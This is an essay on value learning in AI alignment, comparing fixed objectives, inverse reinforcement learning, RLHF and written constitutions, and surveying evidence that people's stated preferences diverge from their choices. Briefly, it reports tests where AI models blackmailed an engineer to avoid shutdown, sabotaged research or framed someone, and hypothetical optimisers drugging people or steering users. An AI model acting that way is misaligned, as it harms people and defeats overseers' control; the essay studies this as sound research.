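# Learning human values from behaviour when people misreport them

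## The proposal to learn values instead of writing them down

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Developers build a system to infer what people value from evidence, act on its current best estimate, and revise that estimate as more evidence arrives, instead of writing down a complete goal for it. The evidence is what people do and say, from the products they buy to the instructions they type. Much of this evidence is unreliable, because people say they value things they never choose and make choices under pressure that don't reflect their values.

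Suppose Ana orders her meals through an AI assistant. She says she wants to eat healthily, and she orders salad at lunch, but in the evening, when she is tired, she orders pizza. Healthy eating is her stated preference, meaning what she says she wants or would choose. Her orders show a revealed preference, meaning what her choices suggest she wants. Only her lunch orders match her stated preference.

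### What a fixed objective leaves out

The usual way to build such an assistant is to fix its goal in advance. The developer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A computer then searches for a policy that will collect as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Researchers call the search reinforcement learning when it works by trial and error. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls this arrangement, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it, the standard model of AI.

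Suppose the developer decides that healthy eating means few calories, and rewards the assistant for keeping Ana's daily total low. A weak optimiser might swap her fries for vegetables, but a strong one would order nothing. The developer can add a calorie minimum, then terms for taste and cost, but the reward will still omit Ana's preference for eating with friends on some evenings.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses a suggestion from 2001 to show why this kind of patching is unlikely to work. The suggestion was to train a recogniser for happy faces and voices, then build a machine that produces as much recognised happiness as it can. The machine would score highest by mass-producing cheap animatronic faces. If the designers insisted on real humans, it could score well by drugging them. If they also forbade drugs, its next-best option would be to stimulate the brain's pleasure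 centres directly. Each patch rules out one method, but the machine still maximises the same score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the worry into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only a smaller number, J, and scarce resources force trade-offs among them all. Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the resource limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when every attribute is 5. If the machine maximises only A + B, those two rise to about 7.1 each and, if zero is the floor for the others, C and D fall to zero, which lowers true utility to about 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises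 at first, levels off, and then falls as the machine moves resources away from the attributes its objective omits.

Their general result is more severe, since optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives true utility below any given level. This holds if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while overall utility stays above some floor.

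Neth (2026) objected that the model covers only objectives that leave out some attributes entirely, whereas a real objective might respond to everything people care about, but too crudely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up that objection and studies other kinds of error. In its simplest framework, the machine's values match the human's on nearly all of a finite list of possible outcomes. A single wrong value is enough to make catastrophe possible, unless people regard some outcome as perfect. The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People rate the four outcomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. A controller that gives the first three outcomes the same ratings but rates the crash 1.0 will steer the trains into the crash.

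The theorem proves that such a controller can pass the developers' check. It does not establish how often training would produce one, and it concerns the limit of ever stronger optimisation. Cross and colleagues take the result as a reason to restrain optimisation itself, for instance with a quantilizer, a system that picks from the top fraction of actions rather than always choosing the best one. But the result also applies to learned objectives. If a machine optimises hard enough, an estimate of Ana's values that is badly wrong about one outcome is as dangerous as a rule that a programmer got wrong.

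There is still a decent case for fixed objectives. They have an excellent record where the objective is complete. In chess and Go, only winning counts, and the standard model produced Deep Blue and AlphaGo. People can also read a written rule before anyone uses it. In the recommendation example, even the flawed objective did some good early on, so a rough goal may work well in a weak system with a narrow job. A flawed objective causes more trouble as the optimiser gets stronger and can affect more things.

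Soares argued that a machine capable enough to work out what its designers meant would not necessarily be motivated to do it. Humans, for example, know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. Developers therefore have to build a system that can recognise what people want and also make it pursue that.

### How the proposal developed

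Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell supplied the first technical piece in 2000. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that maximises it. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Copying the behaviour would be easier, but the copy is of little use once circumstances change. If Ana's pizzeria closes, a record of her past orders gives no guidance, but a reward function that captures what she liked about the pizza can rank the dishes on a new menu.

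Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem the field still faces. For example, a function that gives every outcome zero reward fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other. Their rule of thumb was to prefer, among the functions that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They also assumed that the behaviour was optimal, which is a strong assumption about everyday choices such as what a tired person eats for dinner.

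Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) applied the idea to the machine's own goal. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learning agent, built to maximise a reward signal, will often pursue goals that conflict with people's, because people are not trying to maximise its reward. He proposed "value learners", agents that must learn the utility function (here, much the same thing as a reward function) they are to maximise, weighing each candidate function by its probability. The proposal depends on designers specifying what counts as evidence. In Ana's case, somebody has to decide whether a late pizza is evidence about her values or about her fatigue.

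Soares compared the task with recognising cats. Nobody can write a formal rule that picks out a cat in a video, but engineers can train a recogniser on labelled examples, and perhaps they could train a machine to rate outcomes in the same way. He acknowledged ways this could go wrong. In an old machine learning parable, a program learns to spot tanks hidden in woodland but fails on new pictures, because all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and it had learned to detect brightness. Training data for values might similarly omit a case that seemed too obvious to include, such as a machine that imitates happiness.

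Soares also saw a problem with inferring values from people's reactions. If an operator's friend must go into hiding, the system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who trusts the report may well be happier in the second case, but most people would reject that outcome if they knew the facts.

Russell gave the proposal its best-known form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as three principles for designers, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. First, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Second, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Third, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell defines behaviour very broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions and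 inaction as well as choices, so Ana's remark about healthy eating also counts.

The second principle matters most, and probability theory makes it precise. Before the assistant has seen Ana do anything, it has a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. In one candidate she cares mainly about health, in another mainly about comfort. After each order or remark, the assistant shifts probability towards the candidates that made that evidence more likely, and the result is its posterior belief.

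But Russell points out that if no further evidence could ever arrive, the assistant might as well average the candidates and pursue the average as a fixed goal. Uncertainty changes how the machine should act only because Ana can still tell it something. Russell sees this flow of information from person to machine during use as the main difference between his model and the standard one.

### Comparisons and constitutions

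Developers of large language models have adopted part of this proposal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from users' feedback and then training a policy on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, follows that plan. The language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

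RLHF is a form of value learning, since nobody writes the reward function by hand. It falls short of Russell's proposal because the system learns about preferences mainly during training, and a standard reward model gives each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty. The raters' comparisons may also capture only part of what people collectively value, and good, representative feedback gets harder to collect as models grow, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

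Partly for those reasons, developers also write values down. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a method called Constitutional AI, in which a second AI compares pairs of answers against a written set of principles, the constitution. Its judgments replace the human ratings in the reinforcement learning step. People then have to agree on the principles instead of supplying tens of thousands of labels.

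In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was moving from a simple list of principles to an explanation of why the model should act in certain ways. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, noted that Anthropic uses the document in training to generate data and rank responses, and that it contains some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Developers thus now learn some values from people's comparisons and specify others in prose.

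### What written principles add, and what they leave open

The best evidence for explaining values in prose comes from Anthropic itself. In earlier tests that put AI models into fictional dilemmas, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training that behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The first training set was about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists a very similar temptation. It reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Training on new responses to the same kind of scenario, in which the assistant more often talks through its values and reasons, reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant acts well in both sets, so the gain seems to come from the explanations.

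In a third dataset, which did better still for its size, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude reread each draft answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

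In a separate experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They also found that the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning in models trained on constitutional documents.

These results fit what Ng and Russell found in 2000. A refusal, like any behaviour, is compatible with many motives, and developers can state in a text which motive they intend. That is only a plausible reading, since Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the methods work. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they do not regard the methods as a substitute for sound reinforcement learning. They do not expect a good constitution to prevent cheating if other parts of training reward it.

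The experiments also measure how well a model follows principles that its developer has already chosen, on questions where hardly anyone disagrees, such as whether blackmail is wrong. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* raises harder questions: how people with different values could agree on one constitution, who ensures that everyone reads it the same way, how to revise it as society changes, and what a model should do when the guidelines fail in an ambiguous case. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises Anthropic's constitution for its openness and detail, but observes that many parts offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules and that it generally ranks the company's own interests above those of users.

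One response is to learn the principles too. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives general principles from people's own statements of what they value, and more specific ones from their comparisons and the reasons they wrote down. This gives the public some say in the principles, but it also makes the principles depend on what people report about themselves, the kind of evidence that Ana's dinners put in doubt.

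No constitution will settle those dinners either. If a principle requires the assistant to serve Ana's real interests, the assistant still has to infer those interests from the evidence about her. Perhaps she values her health, and the pizza is a lapse that she would thank the assistant for preventing. Perhaps she loves pizza and talks about healthy eating only because people usually do. She may also want different things at noon and at eight in the evening, or she may have chosen the salad more because of the colleagues at her table than because she wanted it. Everything she has said and ordered so far fits all of these accounts. The assistant still has to decide what she values, because it is evening, she is tired, and it has to order something.

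## Choosing which values the system should learn

Whether pizza is the right order depends on what the designer built the assistant to aim for. More evidence about Ana won't settle what that aim should be, so the designer has to choose it before the system infers anything. The four main candidates are people's stated preferences, their revealed preferences, what they would want if they knew more and had time to reflect, and what someone good at a given role, such as an assistant, would do for them.

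Three cases show the differences. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue although he was trying to win. A smoker wants to quit but buys a pack every morning. A woman who grew up in a village without schooling for girls sincerely says she has no interest in studying. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written about preferences like hers, which adapt to what is available.

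### Words and choices

Doing what people say works for Kasparov, who would have said he wanted to win. It works for the smoker too, until he asks the system to order cigarettes. That request is also a statement of what he wants, and the rule doesn't tell the system which of his statements to follow. The rule works even less well for the woman, because a system that recommends courses would accept what she says and never show her one, which would help keep her in the position that formed her preference.

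A system that reads choices literally does badly in all three cases. It would conclude from Kasparov's losing moves that he preferred to lose. The usual fix is to assume that he was trying to win and played imperfectly. That is surely right, but the system can't infer it from the moves alone. Some Chicago White Sox players lost baseball's 1919 World Series on purpose, and nobody can tell from a scoresheet alone whether a team threw a game or just played badly.

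*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which psychologists show children two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and tell them that they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, even though they understand the rule. They would probably not want a machine to conclude from this that they prefer fewer treats.

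The smoker's purchases suggest that he wants to smoke. Sotala uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Standard utility theory treats a preference as whatever turns a situation into a choice, so it cannot represent the second desire. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that revealed preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts work ahead of relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations.

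The woman has never applied to a school, so her choices agree with her words. A system that looks for problems by comparing the two would flag the smoker, who says one thing and does another, but would find nothing wrong in the woman's case.

### What a person would want on reflection

An idealised preference is what someone would want with full information and time to reflect. The best-known version in AI alignment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy the request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

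Yudkowsky then applies the idea to a superintelligent machine, which he says should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. Fred's diamond illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky describes someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

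The clause about being more the people we wished we were covers desires that a person disowns. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause about maturing together accounts for people's influence on one another, so the machine doesn't extrapolate each person as if they made every decision alone.

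"Coherent" means that the machine acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account from Arbital, a former wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but they might not agree on the best pizza topping. The machine should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips, but should not intervene in their choice of topping.

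Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. When spread and muddle are too high, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. A distant extrapolation also counts more as a warning against an action than as an instruction to take one. If our much wiser descendants would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

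A designer could extrapolate one person's values in the same way. This works well for Kasparov, who would have chosen better moves with better information. It probably works for the smoker too, if he would still want to quit after thinking it through. But according to the Arbital account, self-control raises a further question about which parts of a person should control the others, and somebody has to answer it before the machine can extrapolate anything.

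The method may fail for the woman. Her lack of interest doesn't rest on a factual error like Fred's, so giving her more facts might not change it, and the machine would then treat an effect of her deprivation as one of her values. The designer could instead extrapolate how she would feel if she had grown up near a good school. That answer is more comfortable, but it depends on the designer's choice of a different childhood for her.

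Edelman and colleagues think this happens whenever someone tries to clean up preferences. Deciding what counts as full information or a distorting condition requires a judgment about what is good for people, which the preferences themselves don't contain. The Arbital account partly supports this view, since it describes even phrases like "know more" as complicated and value-laden. It proposes CEV only for a project's second advanced AI, after a more limited one that performs specific tasks.

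Extrapolating someone's wishes also carries a moral risk. Yudkowsky warned that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are unreliable at it and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept their answer. Yudkowsky thought that different precautions apply to a machine powerful enough to grant deadly wishes, but a meal-ordering assistant is surely closer to the friend. If Ana has heard the case for salad and still wants pizza, the claim that a wiser Ana would choose salad is a poor excuse for refusing her order.

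### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the target should be the standards of an AI system's role rather than people's preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the target is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It gives weight to the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

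Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train systems to meet something like a standard, without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. The system still has to learn each user's preferences, but as information about how to help.

In the chess case, a good assistant would help Kasparov prepare but would not pass moves to a player during a game, even if the player asked. A system that served only the player's wish to win would have no reason to refuse. The smoker's case is less clear. Respect for his values favours helping him quit, but respect for his autonomy favours ordering the cigarettes when he insists. A doctor and a shopkeeper would act differently here, so what the assistant should do depends largely on which role the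 designer gives it.

With the woman, the assistant could describe courses and what other people got from them, then leave the decision to her. She fares better under this approach than under the other three candidates, because the assistant doesn't have to decide what she really values. It does have to distinguish widening her options from steering her, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate influence from illegitimate. Role norms can also fail her badly. If everyone in her village thinks that a good teacher leaves girls at home, a system that follows the local standard will do the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, which is partly why they want the people affected to agree on the standards. But people who are used to going without something may agree to standards that deny it to them.

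### How much the system has to learn

These problems matter less if the system has a small job. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described two extremes in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious system learns someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing their goals after they die. A narrow system learns someone's current goals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without adding new ones. It may correct what the person would recognise as a mistake, but it doesn't switch to a radically different plan based on a theory of what they really want.

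Ambitious value learning means learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise (Shah, 2018, *What is ambitious value learning?*). The function must capture what people care about well enough for the AI to make the world better than they could themselves. To test whether this is possible even in principle, Shah allows the designer unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person in any simulated situation with false memories of their life so far. A reader objected that someone with different memories is a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and keeping their real memories, but agreed that their values may still depend on which arguments they happen to hear later.

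In practice a designer has none of these powers. The system might act on its estimate too early, or the estimate might stop being valid in new circumstances. Christiano added that the function would have to cover questions that people are uncertain or inconsistent about, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, or which kinds of creatures matter. He thought it was unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

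Narrow value learning aims for reliable behaviour within one kind of task, where the user can often check the result. For a single dinner, the assistant needs to know Ana's budget, her allergies and what she feels like eating. But this approach seems to give up the largest benefits of AI, since a very capable machine could make long-term plans far better than ours. Christiano argued that some narrow goals have far-reaching benefits. People want to stay in control of their AI systems and to understand the world and their own wishes better, and a system could learn these goals and use all its abilities to pursue them. It could also help people deliberate, so that they could postpone the big questions until they are better placed to answer them. He thought the relationship between narrow learning and controlling superintelligent systems was still poorly understood.

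Narrow systems can't simply be combined into a broad one either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that has a different reward function for each context and tries to maximise the total across all of them. It has an incentive to move its user into the contexts that score highest. If pizza nights earn it higher scores than diet days, it can raise its total by talking Ana out of her diet. The researchers suggest giving the system no preference between sequences of contexts, though they say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale.

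### Whether there is a single reward function to learn

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosophers David Hume and Isaiah Berlin to make a more basic objection to the ambitious approach. Applied to value learning, the objection is as follows.

1. Every method of learning values starts from descriptive facts about what people chose, ranked, corrected or said.
2. Descriptive facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do, and the same choice can come from conviction, whim or social pressure.
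3. A designer can assume that people have a reward function and use the facts to estimate it. But this assumption is itself a normative commitment, and the facts don't support it.
4. The assumption is also false, because values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable: no common scale measures them all.
5. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale.

No reward function can therefore represent human values completely, and a system searching for the true one is searching for something that doesn't exist. Spizzirri adds that the uncertainty Russell recommends doesn't help, because it doesn't allow for the possibility that a person has no reward function.

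The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, and a case from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues makes it plausible. Someone is choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She can't say that either is better. If the options were exactly equal for her, then u(stay) = u(move), where u is the number her reward function assigns. A bonus of $100 for moving should then settle the matter, because u(move + $100) would be greater than u(stay). If the bonus leaves her just as torn, no assignment of numbers fits her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences.

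Spizzirri argues that the system could not resolve conflicts between values by learning people's preferences about how to resolve them, because these higher-level preferences are values too and conflict in the same way. Assuming that objective moral facts exist doesn't help either, since designers would still need a way to tell whether they had found them.

A better reply accepts that values can be incommensurable but argues that a reward function can still work in narrow settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a reward function can't capture all of a person's values, but they point out that people routinely trade values off in such settings. People buying groceries know roughly how much more they would pay for better quality, so a reward function for groceries can describe what they want fairly well.

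Designers can also represent the gaps in a person's preferences. One method gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score, and ranks two options only when their ranges don't overlap. If staying scores 40 to 70 and emigrating scores 50 to 80, the system ranks neither above the other, and adding a $100 bonus to one of them doesn't change that. Spizzirri objects that the system must still act, so it will apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human, and asking about every decision isn't practical. But the system needs to ask only when the ranges overlap and the stakes are high, so an assistant can reasonably ask about emigrating without asking about every lunch.

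In the discussion below his article, Shah offers a more ambitious reply. He suggests ranking every possible sequence of actions, taking the best, and finding a utility function that makes that sequence optimal. Such a function exists if the ranking does, but if some values are incommensurable, there may be no such ranking. The Arbital account gives a more useful example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits those preferences, but this person is still easy to help. You could offer all three toppings at once, or let them choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

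Hume's point is correct, but it shows only that a designer needs a normative premise, not that adopting one is illegitimate. Each of the four candidates is such a premise, which a designer can state openly and defend. The objection therefore succeeds against a single reward function for a person's whole life, but not against more modest versions. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and sees the danger in autonomous systems whose objective no longer responds to the people it affects.

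### What researchers take values to be

Most of the technical literature doesn't discuss this choice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Most of the papers (82%) used preferences to stand for values, while 9% based values on principles. Utility maximisation appeared, openly or implicitly, in 87%, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant.

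Some of this is unsurprising given the sample. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, including the founding work on learning from human preferences, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Researchers who cite that work are likely to use preferences, so the results are good evidence about the preference-learning tradition but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeat the two main figures in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* and also caution that they describe the sample and not every approach. The annotators also had to make difficult judgments. Two readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles and 75% on whether it defined values, but only 54% on whether it treated value as one thing or many.

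Hegemann and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong when a system infers values from past choices. An assistant answers an academic's email while she is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The academic has refused such requests before because she values consistency, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in her name. She would have granted this one, because in an emergency this serious she cares more about the student than about consistency.

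## Measuring how far people's statements differ from their choices

The academic's assistant could have asked her before it replied, but people are often wrong about what they want or what they would do. A misreport is any inaccurate statement about one's own values, and many misreports are sincere. When what Ana says differs from what she orders, the assistant needs to find out why, because the right response depends on the cause.

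### Four causes of misreport

Ana may be unable to put what she values into words. Suppose "healthy" is the nearest word she has for food that doesn't make her sleepy at work. Her orders would then be quite regular, with salad at lunch and whatever she likes in the evening, but they would follow a feature she never mentions. The assistant could look for this by finding which features of a meal predict her orders and comparing them with the reasons she gives.

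She may also be wrong about what she will want. At noon she sincerely expects to want salad at eight, but at eight she wants pizza. In that case her forecasts are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, and they improve if the assistant asks her in the evening, when she is already tired and hungry.

Ana may instead be hiding what she thinks. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until shortly before they fell in 1989. In his account, many opponents kept quiet, so each underestimated how many others there were. A telltale sign of preference falsification is that people's answers change with the audience. Social pressure can distort choices too, for example if Ana orders salad only when her colleagues can see her tray.

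Finally, she may have no settled preference about healthy eating, and give an answer only because someone asked. In that case she is not, strictly speaking, misreporting a value. Her answers will change when the assistant repeats or rewords the question, and they will be a poor guide to what she does next.

A single mismatch between a statement and a choice could have any of the four causes. To tell the causes apart, a researcher has to ask the same people more than once, at different times and in front of different audiences. Most well-known experiments don't do this, so their results need careful interpretation.

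### What people expect of themselves

In the first of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, 65% of participants gave a man what seemed to be lethal electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. People who only heard the experiment described predicted far less obedience. A gentler version, run at the VU University in Amsterdam and published in 2012, also let participants report the experimenter.

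A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described a study in which six people in Rome had spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six panicked, some hallucinated, and the researchers carried on when two asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked the student to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic, with at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention the dangers. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, and then for another seven in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a research ethics committee. A student who objected to the study could post a form anonymously.

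Another 138 students read a detailed description of all this and said what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What 149 other students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The last column slightly understates how many students complied, because nine of the 14 who reported the study had also written the message. In total, 123 of the 149 students, or about 83%, wrote it.

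One group made the predictions and another faced the experimenter, so the figures can't show that any particular student was wrong about herself. Some students who predicted defiance may have suspected that they would obey and been embarrassed to admit it. But the middle column suggests that the error was mostly honest misprediction, because the students had much less reason to flatter the average student and still expected fewer than one in five to obey.

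FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, measured a similar gap in money. Each participant received £20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, another person was due to receive a painful electric shock. The participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 prevented it. At the end, the participant could multiply whatever was left by a random number up to ten, so keeping all the money could earn them as much as £200. Participants had met the other person, who was secretly working with the researchers, and had felt a mild sample shock themselves. They watched the shocks on what they believed was a live video.

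The 20 people who did the real task kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who read a short description and imagined being there, said they would keep £1.53 on average. Everyone in the real task kept some money, but only 7% of those who imagined it said they would. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% wrongly expected participants to be kinder when the money and the shocks were real.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers asked. The written version offered a single choice between spending the £20 to stop every shock and keeping the money. The real task let people keep 60p in one round and nothing in the next. A mean of £1.53 is almost exactly what you get if two of the 26 readers kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing, so the imagined task seems not to have let people keep part of the money. The two groups also had different expectations, since the people in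 the real task thought they had signed up for a study of economic decisions.

A second study helps with this problem. FeldmanHall and colleagues gave new groups three more imagined versions, each more realistic than the last. In the first, 63 people read a fuller description. In the next, 18 people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the last, 15 people also met the other person and felt the sample shock, so only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. The amount people kept rose at every step, including between the two written versions. The final group kept about as much as the people with real money, though with groups this small the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. Still, imagined choices moved closer to real ones as the imagined situation became more realistic, as we would expect if people were mispredicting what they would do. Ana's assistant should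 therefore ask her about dinner at dinner time.

*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used virtual reality to make the footbridge dilemma more lifelike. In this dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Of 20 people who read about it, 10% said they would push him. Of 20 others who stood on a virtual footbridge, 70% pushed him with a joystick. A voice in the simulation had suggested pushing, and participants had ten seconds to respond, so some of them may have just followed the suggestion. Participants also knew that the man was not real, so the study compared statements with simulated actions rather than real ones.

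### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied the gap between what people say and what they do more than anyone, because companies want to know what people will pay for a product before it exists. Hypothetical bias is the difference between the price people say they would pay and the price they accept when the offer is binding. To measure the binding price, a researcher can ask you for the most you would pay and then draw a price at random. If your figure is at least as high as the random price, you have to buy at the random price. Otherwise, you can't buy. Your figure affects whether you buy but not what you pay, so you do best by naming your true maximum.

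Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstate what they will pay by 21% on average. If Ana says she would pay $12.10 for a good salad, correcting for the average overstatement gives $10, although Ana may overstate by more or less than average. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites a larger estimate, a median overstatement of 39%, from an earlier summary that also covered 77 studies.

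The bias is larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people find harder to evaluate. Many researchers prefer to have people choose repeatedly between products with different features and prices, and then to calculate from those choices what each person would pay. This resembles real shopping, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that its estimates were about ten percentage points further off than those from asking people directly, which contradicts marketing textbooks. Comparisons are also the main source of human feedback for language models, so this result is a reason not to assume that people reveal more by comparing than by answering a direct question.

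Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by warning people about it beforehand. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, examined twelve studies of such warnings. The warnings worked in three studies and had mixed results in four, so an assistant can't rely on telling Ana to be realistic.

People can also understate how much they would pay. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid money to avoid eating unpleasant foods, and they bid more when they would really have to eat them. The same people made both kinds of bid, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups, although the imaginary bids always came first. A system therefore shouldn't assume that people always exaggerate how much they would pay. A better generalisation is that people give too little weight to whatever they only imagine, including the disgust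 in this experiment, the cost in the pricing studies, and the money that FeldmanHall's readers gave up so easily.

For many everyday purposes, though, people's words are a decent guide to their choices. An error of about a fifth is tolerable when deciding which lunch to order, and Schmidt and Bijmolt's results suggest that the error is smaller for cheap, ordinary products. People are least reliable about situations they have never been in, such as being asked by a scientist to put their friends at risk.

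### Reasons people give for choices they did not make

Even when people know what they want, they may not know why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that we have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind our choices. In their most famous example, which Wu (2026) describes in *Aligning to Illusions*, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices much as an observer would, by relying on general beliefs about what usually makes someone choose a thing.

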